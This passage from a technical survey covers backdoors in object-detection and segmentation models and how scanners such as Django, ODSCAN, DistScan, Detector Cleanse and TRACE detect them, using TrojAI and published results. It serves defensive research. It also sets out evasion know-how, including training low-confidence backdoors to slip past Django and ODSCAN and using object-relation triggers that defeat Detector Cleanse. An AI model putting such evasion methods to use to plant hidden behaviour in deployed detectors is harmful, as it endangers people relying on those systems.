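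Even an explicit background class can mislead the search for a trigger. Shen and colleagues examined the boxes around one victim object in a detector with a disappearance backdoor. About 85% of them already had high background confidence without the trigger, so a loss averaged over all the boxes starts out low, even though the detector reports the object if just one box survives. In another such model, the loss fell below 0.1, which normally indicates a successful search, but the candidate trigger hid no objects.

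A missing object is just as much of a problem for defences that check inputs at run time, because it leaves no score to examine. In *Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) applied one such defence, STRIP, to three detectors. They measured its AUC, the probability that it rates a random triggered image as more suspicious than a random clean one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. On COCO, STRIP's AUC was 0.64 to 0.73 for generation attacks, which leave a false box to test, and 0.50 to 0.55 for disappearance attacks.

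A trigger can also move a box without changing its class. Cheng and colleagues give the example of an aerial photograph in which the detector reports a roundabout to the right of the real one. A defence that compares only class labels would miss this. Cheng and colleagues treat the attack as two label changes, in which the box on the real roundabout becomes background and a background box next to it becomes "roundabout". Trigger inversion can then use class scores again, but it must also identify which of the thousands of background boxes changed.

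### A trigger that affects only some of the outputs

In a classifier, each triggered image has one output to change, so the loss falls as the attack succeeds. This relationship does not hold in detectors. Shen and colleagues found 84 candidate boxes that overlapped one victim object with an IoU of at least 0.5. The real trigger noticeably raised the target class's probability in only about ten of them. In the others, the average rise was at most one in ten billion.

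A simple calculation shows why this defeats the search. The loss for a box is the negative natural logarithm of the target class's probability. Suppose this probability starts at $10^{-10}$ in all 84 boxes, so the average loss is 23.0. The attacker's real trigger then raises it to 0.9 in ten boxes and leaves the other 74 alone:

$$\frac{10\times 0.105+74\times 23.0}{84}\approx 20.3$$

The attack has worked, because one confident box is enough, but the loss has barely changed. Most of the gradient that updates the candidate trigger now comes from 74 boxes that the backdoor never affected. Shen and colleagues saw this pattern in a real search, where the loss stayed above 10 and the success rate stayed low or fell. To correct this, Django gives more weight to the boxes that seem easiest to change.

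Conditional backdoors are also hard to find by searching for the trigger. If a trigger works only on red cars, a search that averages over cars of every colour gets most of its signal from cars the trigger can't affect. The attacker can also train the model not to respond to near-copies of the trigger, so a candidate doesn't have much effect until it is almost exact. Cheng and colleagues found that against such backdoors even their own search often recovered triggers that worked only 50% to 70% of the time. Patches that fool a clean detector can also succeed more than half the time, because ordinary training leaves weaknesses. Neural Cleanse depends on a clear gap between a planted shortcut and these natural weaknesses, and in detectors the gap can be small.

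### A signal that averaging hides

Many classifier defences compute one number per image. Averaging this number over objects or pixels, the obvious way to adapt these defences, can hide an attack on a single object.

Suppose an image contains ten objects and each has an entropy of 1.5 when the defender blends it with other images. An attacker puts a trigger on one object, and its entropy falls to 0.1. If the image contained only that object, the drop would be obvious. The average over all ten is

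$$\frac{9\times 1.5+0.1}{10}=1.36$$

which is close to the clean value of 1.5. Whether STRIP would catch it depends on how much clean images vary. If their averages follow a bell curve around 1.5 with a standard deviation of 0.15, a cut-off that rejects 1% of clean images lies at about 1.15. The attacked image passes easily. The attacker would have to trigger three of the ten objects before the average fell below the cut-off.

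Segmentation makes the dilution worse. A 512 by 1,024 image has 524,288 pixels, and a car might cover 5,000 of them. If the entropy of the car's pixels fell from 1.5 to 0.1, the image average would fall only to 1.49.

Experiments on segmentation fit this explanation. In the BADSEG study, Zhang and colleagues adapted STRIP by averaging pixel entropy into one score per image. Its AUC was between 0.43 and 0.52 across nine attacks, and it caught at most 11% of triggered images. They also adapted Beatrix, which looks for unusual correlations among a network's internal features. It did little better than chance except when they applied it to a single class and the attack relabelled one kind of background as another, in which case it caught 55% of triggered images. Zhang and colleagues attribute this exception to the large area that background covers, which lets the attack shift the statistics of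 the whole image.

Anti-Backdoor Learning has the same weakness during training. It picks out poisoned examples by their unusually low loss, but most pixels in a poisoned street scene still have correct labels, so the loss for the whole image is not unusually low. Zhang and colleagues found that the losses of clean and poisoned images overlapped heavily. After the defence, the BADSEG attacks still succeeded on 78% to 91% of victim pixels, and mIoU on clean images fell from about 0.63 to between 0.52 and 0.59.

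Two other input checks performed poorly on detectors. TeCo compares how robust predictions are to different kinds of image corruption, and SCALE-UP checks whether predictions stay the same when the pixel values are multiplied. In the detector tests by Zhang and colleagues, TeCo's average AUC on COCO was 0.57 to 0.60 and SCALE-UP's was 0.46 to 0.47, depending on the detector. Both methods alter every pixel in the same way, although the objects usually fill only a small part of the image.

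A defender can avoid the dilution by scoring an image by its most suspicious object, which would lower the score in the example above from 1.5 to 0.1. But one unusual, harmless object can then raise a false alarm. Stop signs are a common example, because their uniform shape and colour let a detector recognise them confidently against almost any background, much as a backdoored detector recognises its trigger. A similar choice arises with video frames, because averaging the score over all of them can hide a trigger that appears in only a few.

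### Neural Cleanse, Tabor and Pixel on detectors

Shen and colleagues took scanners built for image classifiers, adapted them to object detectors, and tested them on 168 detectors from TrojAI, a US government competition in finding backdoored models. The detectors worked on COCO photographs, aerial photographs or artificial traffic-sign scenes. In the backdoored detectors, small polygons acted as triggers that made the detector either mislabel objects or miss them. The scanners had access to the detectors' weights and ten clean images per class.

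Three of the scanners, Neural Cleanse, Tabor and Pixel, are closely related. Tabor is Neural Cleanse with added penalties for candidate triggers that are scattered or that cover too much of the object. Pixel describes the pattern with different mathematics, which makes the search smoother. Shen and colleagues kept these designs but changed the goal of each search to finding a trigger that gives the target label to every box overlapping the victim object. They ran each scanner on all pairs, stopping after an hour, and then again on Django's shortlist. The table gives the range of AUC over six combinations of dataset and detector, where AUC now measures how well a scanner separates backdoored models from clean ones.

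| Scanner | AUC, all pairs, one-hour limit | AUC, shortlisted pairs | Minutes per model with shortlist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 0.53–0.63 | 0.53–0.70 | 11–48 |
| Tabor | 0.25–0.64 | 0.50–0.76 | 5–43 |
| Pixel | 0.38–0.67 | 0.33–0.75 | 5–41 |

On COCO, the one-hour limit explains much of the poor performance. At 23 seconds per pair, Neural Cleanse would have covered only about 160 of the 6,320 pairs. But lack of time can't be the whole explanation, because Neural Cleanse also had an AUC of only 0.53 on SSD with the aerial dataset. That dataset has 18 classes, or 306 pairs, and by the same kind of estimate an hour was enough for almost 90% of them. The shortlist helped in most cases, but no scanner exceeded 0.76 even with it, while Django scored between 0.88 and 1.00 on the same models. A defender who solves the search problem therefore still has to deal with the averaged loss.

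Neural Cleanse failed mostly by flagging clean models. In five of the six combinations it flagged every backdoored model, but only 35% to 52% of the models it flagged had a backdoor. A third to a half of all the models had one, so flagging every model would have worked almost as well.

In a second comparison, by Cheng and colleagues, Neural Cleanse had the opposite problem, finding only 35% of the backdoored detectors. It also wrongly flagged 20% of the clean ones. Its overall accuracy was 58%, compared with 62% for Tabor and 56% for Pixel. Labelling every model clean would have been 51% accurate. The direction of the errors therefore depends on how the defender adapts the method and sets its threshold. A clean result from an adapted scanner is weak evidence that a detector is safe.

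Both comparisons come from largely the same group, which was testing its own scanners against the older methods. Researchers with more interest in those methods might have adapted them better. The competition is a partial check, because the other teams had an incentive to do well. In its harder round on object detection, the best entry apart from ODSCAN had an AUC of 0.763.

### Pruning, fine-tuning and cleaning the input

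Fine-pruning was designed for convolutional networks. It ranks channels to decide which to remove, and each channel records how strongly one learned filter responds at every position in the image. Transformer-based detectors such as DINO also use attention to pass information between parts of the image, and the model recalculates the attention weights for every image. Ranking fixed filters does not show which parts of the attention mechanism to remove. Dunnett and colleagues say that how to prune attention effectively is an open question.

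Pruning can also fail on models that have channels to rank. In the BADSEG study, Zhang and colleagues removed up to 10% of the channels in the final layer, and attack success changed by less than two percentage points. They suggest that segmentation models spread the trigger's features over many channels and positions. They did not test heavier pruning or include the fine-tuning step, so full fine-pruning might still help somewhat.

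Ordinary fine-tuning runs unchanged on any detector or segmentation model, but its effect depends heavily on how much clean data the defender has. Fine-tuning on 1% of the training data barely weakened the BADSEG attacks. Using 10% cut their success rates from 91–98% to 49–58%, which is still dangerous if the attack makes a car vanish from the segmentation map.

The results for detectors are worse. Dunnett and colleagues compared fine-tuning, pruning, the two combined, and FT-SAM, which fine-tunes towards weights whose performance changes little when they shift slightly. They used 500 clean images for PASCAL VOC and 100 for a traffic-sign dataset. The best of the four still left a median attack success rate of 94.5% on PASCAL VOC and 65.3% on traffic signs. One reason is that the loss covers many boxes, which dilutes the correction for the attacked object.

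A defender can also clean each image before it reaches the model, for example by compressing it to blur out a small trigger. A classifier can often tolerate this because the main object is still recognisable after the image loses some detail. A detector also has to place the edges of each box, and a small error matters more when the object is small. If cleaning shifts the predicted box of a 100-pixel-wide square object sideways by 2 pixels, the IoU with the true box is still 0.96. For an object 10 pixels wide, the same shift lowers it to 0.67, which is below the stricter thresholds that some versions of mAP include. Heavy cleaning may also erase small objects.

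BadDet+ (Dunnett et al.) tested JPEG compression at several strengths on FCOS and DINO. No setting substantially reduced attack success without a large loss of mAP. At the setting that worked best against misclassification attacks, the detectors still reported the attacker's class for more than 60% of triggered objects and the correct class for fewer than 45%. The study measured accuracy only as overall mAP, so it does not show how much of the loss came from badly placed boxes rather than missed or mislabelled objects.

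## Checking a detector for a backdoor before it is used

A defender who downloads a trained detector wants to know whether it contains a backdoor before connecting it to a camera. The detector's accuracy on clean images looks normal, and the defender has no image containing the trigger. Of the four scanning methods researchers have proposed, Django and ODSCAN search for a trigger, module inconsistency analysis compares two parts of the detector, and DistScan counts how often the detector predicts each class. The methods need different kinds of access, and each misses attacks that another can find.

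### The TrojAI detectors

Most of the evidence for Django and ODSCAN comes from TrojAI, the competition that also supplied the detectors used to test Neural Cleanse, Tabor and Pixel. IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, started the programme in 2020. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) explains that the programme concentrated on finished models because many organisations get their models from outside suppliers and never see the training data.

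Two rounds covered object detection. Round 10 had 144 detectors trained on COCO, with two designs and two attacks (misclassification and disappearance). Round 13 was harder. According to *object-detection-feb2023*, the documentation from NIST, the US standards institute that ran the tests, teams received 128 detectors to practise on, and NIST tested their scanners on 192 others that it kept private. The detectors were trained on the traffic-sign scenes or the aerial photographs and used three designs (SSD, Faster R-CNN and the transformer-based DETR). The round added generation attacks and attacks that shift a box to one side.

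Some of the triggers in round 13 worked only in the right colour, texture or shape, or only on a certain part of the object. NIST also taught the detectors to ignore incorrect versions of the triggers by putting those versions into images without changing the labels. Each scanner had ten minutes per detector.

Some teams trained a classifier on the weights of many clean and backdoored models, then used it to judge new ones without searching for triggers. This takes only seconds per model, but Reese and colleagues report that it works much less well on large models than on small ones. In round 13, the best AUC from weight analysis was 0.694, according to Cheng and colleagues. Most defenders could not use this method because they would need dozens of labelled detectors similar to the one they want to check. NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* (2023) lists the round 13 test detectors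 as available, so developers can now practise on them, but the set can no longer serve as a blind test.

### Django: more weight for the boxes that respond

Trigger inversion fails on detectors partly because the real trigger may affect only ten of the 84 boxes around an object, which leaves the average loss almost unchanged. Django solves this by giving the boxes unequal weights. For box $k$, the loss is

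$$L_k=-\,\mathrm{IoU}(b_k,b^{*})\;\phi(p_k^{\gamma};\mu,\sigma)\;\log p_k$$

Here $p_k$ is the box's predicted probability for the suspected target class, and the IoU term measures how well the box overlaps the true object. The function $\phi$ is a bell curve centred at $\mu$ with width $\sigma$, and $\gamma$ is a fixed exponent. A box counts most when its probability is near $\mu$.

The search starts with $\mu=0.1$ and $\sigma=2$. A curve that wide is almost flat between 0 and 1, so all the boxes get about equal weight. The search then adjusts $\mu$ and $\sigma$ together with the candidate trigger, and the curve narrows and moves towards higher probabilities. Boxes that never respond to the trigger and boxes that have already changed class soon get almost no weight, so the search concentrates on boxes that are close to changing.

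Suppose the ten vulnerable boxes have reached a probability of 0.4 and the other 74 are still at $10^{-10}$. Without weights, the ten boxes contribute 0.5% of the total loss. If the curve is centred at 0.4 with a width of 0.1, $\gamma=1$ and every box has the same overlap, they contribute 94%, so the next change to the candidate trigger depends mainly on them. The weights also correct the misleadingly low loss in disappearance attacks.

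Django also needs a shortlist of class pairs, since a full search would take too long. Shen and colleagues found that when a backdoored detector sees a clean object of the victim class, it often gives the target class a slightly raised probability. They run clean images of each class through the detector and record the five most probable classes for each box. A pair goes on the shortlist if the second class appears in at least half of the records for the first. For the traffic-sign detectors, this reduced the average number of pairs from 2,602 to 47. The shortlist included the correct pair for more than 88% of the backdoored detectors. When the correct pair is missing, the later search is unlikely to find the backdoor.

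In 2023, Shen and colleagues reported an average AUC of 0.913 on 168 detectors from the two TrojAI rounds. They tested how much each part of the method contributed on eight detectors per design. Without the unequal weights, AUC fell from 1.00 to 0.75 for SSD and from 0.88 to 0.75 for both Faster R-CNN and DETR. Without the shortlist, it fell to between 0.50 and 0.63 because the search ran out of time. With the full method, a scan took 4 minutes on average for DETR and 35 minutes for Faster R-CNN on traffic signs, and five of the six combinations of dataset and design took longer than the ten minutes that NIST allowed.

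Django needs the detector's weights and about ten clean images per class. Its main test left out generation attacks. A separate test of those attacks, on groups of five clean and five backdoored detectors, gave an AUC of 0.80.

An attacker who knows about Django can evade it by training the backdoor to produce less confident predictions. Shen and colleagues trained detectors to give the target class a confidence of 0.80, 0.60 or 0.51 when the trigger was present. Django detected the backdoors at 0.80 and 0.60 but missed the one at 0.51. Lowering the confidence also makes the attack weaker, because the detector discards boxes that score below its threshold. At 0.51, the attack succeeded every time with a threshold of 0.1 but only 57% of the time with a threshold of 0.6.

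### ODSCAN: background as a class

ODSCAN came out a year after Django and covers more kinds of attack with one search. It can do this because it treats background as an ordinary class, so missing, invented and shifted objects all become changes of class.

ODSCAN first chooses which pairs of classes to search. It puts random patches on or near the objects of each class and averages the probability of every other class over the nearby boxes. In one backdoored COCO detector, "bear", the attacker's target, had the second-highest probability in boxes around patched horses. ODSCAN keeps only the five highest-scoring pairs overall, far fewer than Django does. In a test on backdoored detectors, the five included the correct pair for 35 of 36. Skipping this step increased the average scan time from about 7 minutes to 143.

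ODSCAN then searches for a trigger for each pair. It puts the candidate trigger near the victim object, since Cheng and colleagues found that most triggers in the TrojAI detectors stop working when they are far away. The loss is

$$L=\sum_i s_i\,w_i\,(-\log p_i)$$

where $p_i$ is again the probability of the target class in box $i$. The sign $s_i$ is $+1$ for boxes that overlap the victim object with an IoU of at least 0.5 and $-1$ for the rest, which discourages triggers that change boxes elsewhere. For generation attacks, where the victim is background, the signs are reversed. The weight $w_i$ is 1 for the first 20 rounds of the search. For the last ten rounds it equals $p_i$, so boxes that have begun to respond dominate the loss. In one example the loss fell slowly during the first stage and then dropped sharply once these weights took effect.

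Many round 13 detectors respond only to a precise trigger, and an unrestricted search tends to produce scattered dots that have no effect on them. ODSCAN therefore confines the candidate trigger to a polygon inside a small square and adjusts both the polygon's outline and the pattern inside it. Among 12 clean and 12 backdoored detectors, ODSCAN found 11 of the backdoors with this restriction and 6 without it.

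In its last step, ODSCAN reports a backdoor only if the recovered trigger succeeds on at least 60% of the images and the target class has a confidence of at least 0.8. The confidence rule helps because patches that exploit a clean detector's natural weaknesses usually produce less confident predictions than a planted trigger does. When Cheng and colleagues removed this rule, false alarms rose from one to four among the 12 clean detectors.

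Reese and colleagues count 594 detectors in the whole evaluation, 290 of them with backdoors. In the main test, on TrojAI detectors, ODSCAN found 95% of the backdoored models and wrongly flagged 6% of the clean ones, an overall accuracy of 94.7%. It found all 15 box-shifting backdoors, 50 of 52 misclassification backdoors, 44 of 47 disappearance backdoors and 14 of 16 generation backdoors. On the private test sets, where Cheng and colleagues could not tune the scanner to the answers as easily, its AUC was 0.951 in round 10 and 0.926 in round 13.

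ODSCAN also found at least 90% of the backdoors in each of four small groups where the trigger was two ordinary objects in the same image, such as a traffic light and a sign. It could do this because a patch resembling one of the objects can stand in for it. The objects did not have to be in a particular position, unlike in the example of the person under an umbrella.

The defender needs the detector's weights and usually about 20 clean images per class. The scan took between 3 and 13 minutes on average, depending on the dataset and design. Its main weakness is that the defender has to guess the trigger's size. The scan found 11 of 12 backdoors when the search square was 6% as wide as the image, but only five at 12% and three at 25%. The injected triggers in that test were small, so a large square left too much room for patterns that did not match them. A defender who doesn't know the trigger's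 size would have to repeat the scan with squares of several sizes, which takes longer and raises the chance of a false alarm.

Cheng and colleagues also conclude that ODSCAN resists low-confidence backdoors, which their figures only partly support. The search recovered working triggers when the attacker had trained the target confidence down to 0.80, 0.60 or 0.51. These triggers produced confidences of 0.73, 0.57 and 0.50, far above the 0.002 of a clean detector. But the published rule requires 0.8 to call a detector backdoored, so ODSCAN would have called all three clean.

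### Comparing the two stages of a detector

Module inconsistency analysis checks a two-stage detector for a backdoor without searching for a trigger. For each region, it compares the proposal network's score for containing an object with the classification head's class scores. Zhang (2024), in *Towards Robust Object Detection*, reasoned that a backdoor often sits mainly in one of these two parts. When the trigger hides a pedestrian, for example, the proposal network may still score the region as an object while the classification head labels it background.

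For each region, the method takes the absolute difference between the proposal network's score and the classification head's score. If the scores are 0.9 and 0.2, the difference is 0.7. The method discards very small differences, averages the rest over all regions and images, and flags the detector if the average is above 0.58.

Zhang tested this on four two-stage detectors trained on COCO, with a white-patch disappearance attack like that of Luo and colleagues. The average difference was 0.46 to 0.55 for the clean versions and 0.61 to 0.72 for the backdoored ones. The threshold of 0.58 separates the two groups by only 0.03 on each side, so a detector of another design could easily fall on the wrong side.

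The larger problem is that the algorithm needs triggered images as input. A defender checking a downloaded detector usually has none, and one who does have them already has strong evidence of an attack. The analysis is therefore more useful as a second test after ODSCAN or Django has produced a candidate trigger. It can also show which part of the detector to reset during a repair. It does not apply to one-stage detectors such as YOLO.

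### DistScan: counting predicted classes

*Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, August 2026) uses only clean images. During training, a detector learns how common each class is. If 30% of the labelled objects are people, a clean detector's many low-confidence predictions will tend to favour people to a similar degree. Wang and colleagues found that poisoned training disturbs this balance even when no trigger is present.

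Their method, DistScan, works on the candidate boxes before non-maximum suppression. The defender

1. runs a set of clean images through the detector and collects the candidate boxes;
2. discards boxes with a confidence below 0.0005;
3. counts how many of the remaining boxes predict each class, and divides by the total to get the share of each class;
4. calculates the share of each class among the labelled objects in the training data;
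5. measures the distance between the two sets of shares, and flags the detector if it exceeds a threshold.

The distance is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. For distributions $P$ and $Q$ with the average $M=(P+Q)/2$, it is

$$\mathrm{JS}(P,Q)=\tfrac12\sum_c P_c\ln\frac{P_c}{M_c}+\tfrac12\sum_c Q_c\ln\frac{Q_c}{M_c}$$

Suppose the training data is 50% cars, 30% people and 20% dogs, and the detector's candidate boxes are 40% cars, 20% people and 40% dogs. Then $P=(0.5,0.3,0.2)$, $Q=(0.4,0.2,0.4)$ and $M=(0.45,0.25,0.3)$. The first sum is

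$$0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.45}+0.3\ln\frac{0.3}{0.25}+0.2\ln\frac{0.2}{0.3}\approx 0.0263$$

The second sum is about 0.0233, and half the total is 0.025. This value is in nats because the formula uses natural logarithms, and the largest possible value is $\ln 2$, about 0.69. Whether 0.025 is suspicious depends on how much clean detectors of the same design usually differ from their training data.

The direction of the change can also indicate the type of attack. Wang and colleagues found that misclassification and generation attacks raised the share of the target class, while disappearance attacks lowered the share of the class they hide. In the example, a defender would suspect that "dog" is a target class and could search for triggers that lead to it. The Sponge and Blinding attacks changed the shares of many classes at once.

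DistScan doesn't need the detector's weights, but it can't be used on the many online services that return only boxes that have passed a score threshold and non-maximum suppression. The defender also needs to know how many objects of each class the training data contains. Some suppliers publish these counts, but a dishonest supplier could publish false ones that match the backdoored detector.

The method's accuracy can depend heavily on the choice of images and the cut-off for weak boxes. Wang and colleagues used ordinary photographs for YOLOv5. For Faster R-CNN, they cut out ten objects of each class and resized them to a common size, because its classification head learns from individual regions rather than whole scenes. Using whole photographs instead lowered the method's average accuracy for Faster R-CNN on PASCAL VOC from 96% to 68%. Raising the cut-off from 0.0005 to 0.001 lowered the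 accuracy for Faster R-CNN on COCO from 95% to 68%, but hardly affected it for YOLOv5. A defender with a different two-stage detector would have to find suitable settings again, which would require some detectors known to be clean.

### DistScan's results, and how far to trust them

Wang and colleagues tested DistScan on 288 detectors, of which 72 were clean and 216 had one of three scene-level backdoors: Sponge, Blinding or global misclassification. The detectors were YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN models trained on PASCAL VOC or COCO. The researchers compared 18 backdoored detectors with 18 clean ones for each of the 12 combinations of attack, dataset and detector design.

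| Scan | Accuracy on YOLOv5 | Accuracy on Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|
| DistScan | 92–100% | 92–100% |
| Module inconsistency analysis | Not applicable | 50–89% |
| ODSCAN | 50% | 50% |

DistScan's mean accuracy over the 12 combinations was 96.99%. ODSCAN labelled every detector clean, and because half the detectors in each combination were clean, its accuracy was 50% throughout.

These accuracies are higher than a defender should expect, because Wang and colleagues set each method's threshold to the value that gave the best accuracy on the detectors being tested. With 18 clean and 18 backdoored detectors, even a random score would reach about 59% on average if the tester could choose the threshold afterwards. DistScan's results are far above that, so the choice of threshold alone cannot explain them. But a defender with one suspect detector has to fix the threshold in advance. Wang and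 colleagues also tried a version that sets it from clean detectors alone, which is closer to real use. Django's comparison and ODSCAN's tests of older scanners also used thresholds chosen for the best accuracy.

AUROC, another name for AUC, avoids the problem because it doesn't depend on a threshold. DistScan's AUROC was between 0.91 and 1.00 in every combination. For module inconsistency analysis, it ranged from 0.91 for global misclassification on PASCAL VOC to 0.00 for Sponge on both datasets. A value of zero means that the analysis separated Sponge detectors from clean ones completely but in the wrong order, rating every Sponge detector less suspicious than every clean one. Wang and colleagues explain that scene-level attacks corrupt both the placing and labelling of boxes, which removes the disagreement the analysis is designed to detect.

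The test also included only very strong backdoors. Wang and colleagues kept a backdoored detector only if its mAP was above 0.6 on clean images and below 0.05 on triggered ones. A weaker backdoor may still be dangerous, but it may disturb the class shares less and be harder to find.

DistScan was less accurate against attacks on single objects. Wang and colleagues trained 360 more detectors on PASCAL VOC, adding two models, YOLOv8 and DETR, and the generation, regional misclassification and disappearance attacks of Chan and colleagues. DistScan's mean AUROC was 0.87, compared with 0.73 for module inconsistency analysis and 0.58 for ODSCAN. This means DistScan would rate a clean detector as more suspicious than a backdoored one in about one comparison out of eight. An attack that changes one object leaves most of the detector's behaviour unchanged, so it should shift the class shares less.

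### Why ODSCAN found nothing

Wang and colleagues attribute ODSCAN's failure on scene-level attacks partly to its first step, which looks for a link between one victim class and one target class. Sponge produces false boxes of many classes, so it has no single target, while Blinding and global misclassification affect objects of every class, so they have no single victim. They also point out that the search covers only a limited range of trigger shapes and sizes. When they increased the number of search steps from 30 to 100, ODSCAN still recovered no meaningful trigger.

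The lack of a target class is a convincing explanation for Sponge but less so for the other two attacks, because a trigger that affects every class also affects any pair of classes that ODSCAN searches. Cheng and colleagues made this argument about global misclassification and tested it on traffic-sign detectors of three designs. ODSCAN found 29 of 30 backdoored detectors and wrongly flagged none of the 30 clean ones. The two studies therefore report opposite results for the same kind of attack.

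The form of the trigger may account for much of the difference. Wang and colleagues say that ODSCAN looks for a patch of a single colour and so cannot recover a chessboard. Cheng and colleagues describe a more flexible search that also adjusts the pattern. It recovered triggers as complex as a small traffic sign, although they supplied the target class in that test. The two groups also used different images and detectors. Since ODSCAN flagged none of the 216 backdoored detectors in the later test, its settings may have been unsuitable for those models. The 50% figure shows that a defender can run ODSCAN with its published settings and get a clean result for a badly compromised detector, but it doesn't prove that trigger inversion can never find a scene-level backdoor.

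### Choosing a scan

The choice depends first on what the defender can read from the detector.

| What the defender has | Scan to use | Attacks it found in tests | Attacks it may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights and about 20 clean images per class | ODSCAN | Wrong class, missing, invented or shifted objects | Scene-level attacks, low-confidence backdoors, triggers of an unexpected size |
| Weights and about 10 clean images per class | Django | Wrong class and missing objects | Very low-confidence backdoors and some generation attacks |
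| Scores from both stages of a two-stage detector, and triggered images | Module inconsistency analysis | Missing objects | Sponge, and attacks that change both stages |
| Candidate boxes, clean images and training class counts | DistScan | Scene-level attacks and, less reliably, attacks on single objects | Backdoors that barely change the class shares |
| Final boxes only | None of these | | |

A defender with full access should run both DistScan and ODSCAN, because they look for different signs. DistScan is the better choice when the main concern is a detector that fails across the whole scene. ODSCAN has the stronger record on attacks that use a small patch to mislabel or hide a single object, at least on TrojAI's detectors. If DistScan finds that one class is unusually common, the defender can extend ODSCAN's search to that class, even if it isn't in the five pairs ODSCAN would normally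 check.

The detector's design also limits the options. ODSCAN and Django have worked on one-stage, two-stage and transformer detectors, though Django is slow on Faster R-CNN. DistScan suits YOLOv5 best, because ordinary photographs are enough and DistScan's settings matter less there. To use DistScan on Faster R-CNN, the defender should use cropped objects and first check the settings on detectors known to be clean.

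A scan that finds nothing is weak evidence against a backdoor triggered by a large everyday object, such as a basketball, or by the positions of two objects. The search squares in ODSCAN and Django are too small for a large object, and neither scanner looks for particular arrangements of objects. A defender who suspects such a trigger can photograph likely objects and arrangements and compare the detector's output with and without them. The defender needs only the final boxes for this comparison, and can also time the detector on the same images to check for the slowdown that Sponge causes.

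## Catching or cleaning triggered images while a detector runs

A scan before deployment can miss a backdoor, and people who use a detector through an online service usually can't scan it. In both cases, users can still test each image as it arrives by sending the detector altered copies and comparing the results. Of the three methods designed for this, TRACE and ODPure need only the final boxes with their classes and scores, while Detector Cleanse also needs the probability of every class for each box.

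The defender then has to choose between rejecting suspicious images and cleaning images so that a trigger no longer works. Rejecting an image leaves the system without detections at that moment, which is acceptable for an entry camera that can take a second photograph, but not for a moving car. An attacker could stick a trigger on a lamp post and make the car reject every frame that contains the post. False alarms also cause gaps, since a false-alarm rate of 1% at 30 frames a second would discard a frame about every three seconds.

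Cleaning images lets the detector keep working, but it also alters harmless images and doesn't alert anyone to an attack. If the defence rejects suspicious images instead, the defender can investigate them. They may show what the trigger looks like, and they can provide the triggered examples that module inconsistency analysis needs.

### Detector Cleanse: blending clean objects into each box

Chan and colleagues proposed Detector Cleanse in 2022, together with their four attacks. It applies the idea behind STRIP to one box at a time. The defender

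1. collects 100 crops of clean objects from various classes, which can come from a different dataset;
2. runs the detector on the incoming image and blends each crop into each predicted box;
3. calculates the entropy of the class probabilities for each blended version of a box, and averages it over the 100 versions;
4. rejects the image if the average for any box falls outside a set interval.

As in STRIP, low entropy is suspicious, and in a detector it suggests an invented or mislabelled object. Entropy that is too high suggests a disappearance attack, because the trigger has weakened the correct class and the remaining probability is spread more evenly. The high-entropy check only works if the detector still returns a weak box for the object. The defender can use the position of the suspicious box to decide where to look for the trigger.

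Chan and colleagues tested the method on a Faster R-CNN trained on PASCAL VOC, with 500 clean and 500 triggered images. They set the interval at 0.51 ± 0.30, where 0.30 is about twice the standard deviation of the entropy among clean boxes. Accuracy was 91% for generation attacks, 89% for regional misclassification, 87% for disappearance and 83% for global misclassification.

Detector Cleanse's error rates are worse than they first appear. For generation attacks, Chan and colleagues report a false acceptance rate of 4.1% and a false rejection rate of 4.9%. These two rates and the accuracy add up to 100%, so the rates seem to be shares of all 1,000 images. If so, Detector Cleanse missed 8.2% of the triggered images and rejected 9.8% of the clean ones for generation attacks, and missed 15.4% and rejected 10% for disappearance attacks.

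Crowded scenes would produce more false alarms, because one unusual box is enough to reject an image. If entropy follows a bell curve, about 4.6% of clean boxes fall more than two standard deviations from the mean. If boxes also vary independently, the chance of rejecting a clean image is $1-0.954^2$, or 9%, with two boxes and 31% with eight.

### What Detector Cleanse assumes about the attack

A defender using Detector Cleanse doesn't need to know whether the backdoor hides objects or mislabels them, because Chan and colleagues used the same two-sided interval for all four attacks. Zhang and colleagues, who later developed TRACE, object in their *Supplementary Material for "Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models"* that the method applies different criteria to different attacks, so the defender would have to know the attack in advance. This criticism is only partly fair,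 since they also used the same interval for every attack when they rebuilt the method for their own tests.

Detector Cleanse assumes that the trigger is a small, strong pattern that keeps working when the defender blends something over it. A trigger based on the relation between two objects doesn't behave this way. Zhao and colleagues tested Detector Cleanse on 30 samples triggered by their umbrella backdoor. It flagged 16.7% of them (which would be five samples) when the backdoor mislabelled the person and 3.3% (which would be one) when it hid the person. They explain that the added features break the relation between person and umbrella, so the entropy looks normal.

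Detector Cleanse also did poorly against ordinary patches when Zhang and colleagues tested it, with an average AUC on COCO between 0.63 and 0.66 for three detector designs. They rebuilt the method from its published description because no official code was available, and they were comparing it with their own defence. The original results may be too favourable and these too harsh, but a defender shouldn't count on 90% accuracy with a new detector.

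### TRACE: changing the background and the foreground

TRACE, which Zhang and colleagues published in 2025, starts from the observation that every attack on a detector makes an object appear, makes one vanish, or does both. Misclassifying a car as a person, for example, removes a car and adds a person. TRACE has a separate test for each effect.

The first test changes the background. Detectors rely partly on context, so their confidence in a real object varies with the scene around it. Zhang and colleagues cut out a person, a dog and a trigger that detectors reported as a person, and pasted each onto ten backgrounds. Across three detectors, confidence in the real person and dog varied considerably, while confidence in the trigger stayed high. They suggest this happens because the attacker puts the same trigger in many training scenes, so the detector never learns to associate it with a particular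 background.

TRACE blends whole background pictures into the image, because cutting out every object in every image would take too long. Each blend is 15% background and 85% original, which leaves the objects recognisable. After 30 blends, the defender calculates the variance in the detector's confidence for each object. The image's score is the lowest of these variances, because an average could hide one suspicious object.

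Stop signs and similar objects would cause false alarms, because the detector's confidence in them is steady too. TRACE therefore compares each object with a reference picture of its class, using a standard measure of visual similarity, and ignores objects that match well. One public picture per class is enough, or 80 for COCO.

The second test looks for hidden objects using stop signs, which detectors recognise unusually reliably. TRACE makes 50 copies of the image and pastes several small, non-overlapping stop signs at random positions in each. It then measures how much the detector's confidence in the signs varies and records any new detections. In a clean image, the confidence is high wherever the sign is. Near a disappearance trigger, it drops sharply because the trigger suppresses everything around it. If a sign covers the trigger completely, the detector recognises the sign again and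 the hidden object may reappear.

A single score combines the two tests. With $V_F$ as the variance in the foreground test and $V_B$ as the variance in the background test, it is

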